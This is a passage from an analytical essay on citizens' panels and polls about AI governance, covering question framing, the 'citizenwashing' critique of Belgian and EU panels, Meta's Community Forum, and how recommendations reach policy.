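American polls show a similar difference. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) gives its main result in the title, and Pew Research Center (2026) found that only 22% of 3,488 adults considered it not too important or not at all important for their country to lead in developing AI. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters in an April 2026 survey preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The same people can want both leadership and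 safety, and only the second kind of question requires them to choose.

Sponsors can choose the comparison that suits them. In *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, Jones (2026) reports on a survey done for a coalition of artists' organisations that wants limits on AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) advises campaigners on which subjects to raise. In a test with 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children were the most likely to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A workshop that opened with children's use of chatbots would probably produce stronger demands for regulation than one that opened with extinction, regardless of which danger is greater.

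### Whether stopping is an option

The survey in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 American voters whether society should pause, slow, maintain or accelerate AI progress. Workshops often don't ask this. Meta's participants discussed how chatbots and agents should behave, which assumes that Meta will build them. Belgium's panel was supposed to propose a direction for the EU on AI. One member wrote in a poem for the panel's report that "a world without AI is gone". Others may well have agreed, but the panel's task gave them little occasion to test that belief.

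Organisers can reasonably answer that neither Belgium nor a team designing chatbots can stop AI, and that people's time is better spent on choices somebody can make. That justifies not asking participants whether to stop AI, but it doesn't justify quoting the results as evidence that the public accepts AI, because participants had no chance to refuse it. A compromise would be to let people reject a particular use. For example, Meta's participants could have had the option of saying that an agent should never act without being asked.

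Petit and Oleart (2026) conclude in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that the Belgian panel and a European Commission panel on virtual worlds, both of which they observed in person, built support for existing policy that large technology companies had helped to shape. By "citizenwashing" they mean giving the impression that the public has a say without seriously considering their views. The same consultancy, Missions Publiques, organised both panels, and participants learned about the technology partly through demonstrations like those at a trade fair. Petit and Oleart found that the recommendations mostly matched EU policy on investment and partnerships with business.

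The Belgian panel's text only partly fits this. It does call for large investments, but it also criticises monopolies and asks for a "fresh perspective" on the economic system, which Google or Meta would be unlikely to write. Press Club Brussels Europe also points to a gap between the panel's worries, especially about the environment and deepfakes, and the EU's AI Act. Petit and Oleart had no differently organised panel to compare with, so they can't show how much the organisers' framing changed the recommendations. The sixty Belgians might have wanted investment in European AI anyway. Petit and Oleart's criticism seems strongest on process, because a panel of individuals chosen by lot leaves out trade unions and campaign groups, which would bring their own facts and demands.

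### What organisers can do about it

Organisers usually have an advisory group check the briefing for balance. The People's Panel had one with members from the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science and the Public, and Milltown Partners, the company that ran the AI Fringe. Belgium had an oversight committee. Like a table of AI experts, such a group can miss an assumption that all its members share, so it would help to include somebody who thinks AI is overrated and somebody who wants to halt it.

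Participants can also write the scenarios themselves, though this is uncommon. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) reviewed 59 works and found only 5 in which people without expertise wrote or created all the scenarios. Even when participants write them, researchers' instructions can affect which scenarios they discuss. *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026) describes a citizens' panel on a technology that detects vibrations through fibre-optic cables. Participants invented future worlds, and the researchers then told them to drop the most utopian and the most dystopian and explore the two that remained. This probably made the discussion of fibre-optic cables more careful, but in a workshop on AI the same instruction would remove both the catastrophe and the abundance that many experts are arguing about.

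Measuring opinions before and after an event shows how much they changed. The Belgian organisers recorded participants' attitudes to AI at both points and gave them a test on AI. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports participants' attitudes to technology and use of chatbots, which helps readers judge who took part. Before the 2023 forum, 49.8% of the 393 American participants thought AI had a positive impact, and more than half thought so afterwards, according to NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*. As with the World Climate role-play, this comparison can't show what caused the change. People may have become more positive because they learned more, because they enjoyed the event, or because a company that sells AI had arranged it.

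A control group that answers both questionnaires without attending would show how much opinions changed because of the news. It would not separate learning from persuasion, since everyone who attended got the same briefing. To separate them, organisers would have to give randomly chosen groups different briefings, such as one written by critics of the technology. Even professional surveyors often leave out this kind of comparison. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) acknowledges that its survey did not systematically vary question wording because the survey was already long.

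Varying the briefing is easy in a large poll. A panel of 12 or 60 people is probably better protected against the effects of framing if participants choose some of the speakers after the first day, when they know what they want to ask.

### From recommendation to decision

None of the five attempts has a clearly documented effect on a particular law, budget or product. The Royal Society used its dialogue in its own report, so the public's views fed into a recommendation, but a government would still have had to act on it. Connected by Data (2024), an organiser of the People's Panel, said in March 2024 that the process was still having a "ripple effect" on policy discussions, and the AI Fringe gave the panel its own chapter in a report on the event. These are signs of attention rather than of an effect on policy, and they come from people involved in the project.

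Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, said that the panel's vision would inform the policies of the European Commission and the Belgian government. But negotiators had finished the AI Act before the panel reported, so the citizens could not influence the main European law on AI. The members asked decision-makers to follow up on their work, and were surprised at how little interest the Belgian media had shown.

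Meta is in a different position because it both pays for the forum and makes the product, which it could change within weeks. Democracy Technologies quotes a Meta employee who called the commitment to use such input "very real" but said the company was still working out how. Writing for Meta, Broxmeyer (2024) explains in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that the company publishes the results so that other companies, researchers and governments can use them too. Meta has not promised to adopt what a majority recommends. Outsiders would learn more if it listed each proposal with majority support and said what it had done about it.

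The Swiss assembly is too recent to judge, and its proposals go to political authorities that did not organise it.

Citizens' assemblies on other subjects have had more influence when a decision was already planned or promised. Ireland held referendums on marriage equality and abortion after its assemblies discussed them, and voters changed the constitution both times. A panel on AI has no such vote ahead of it, but its organisers could still settle, before inviting anyone, which minister or company will respond to the recommendations, by what date, and which decisions will still be open by then.
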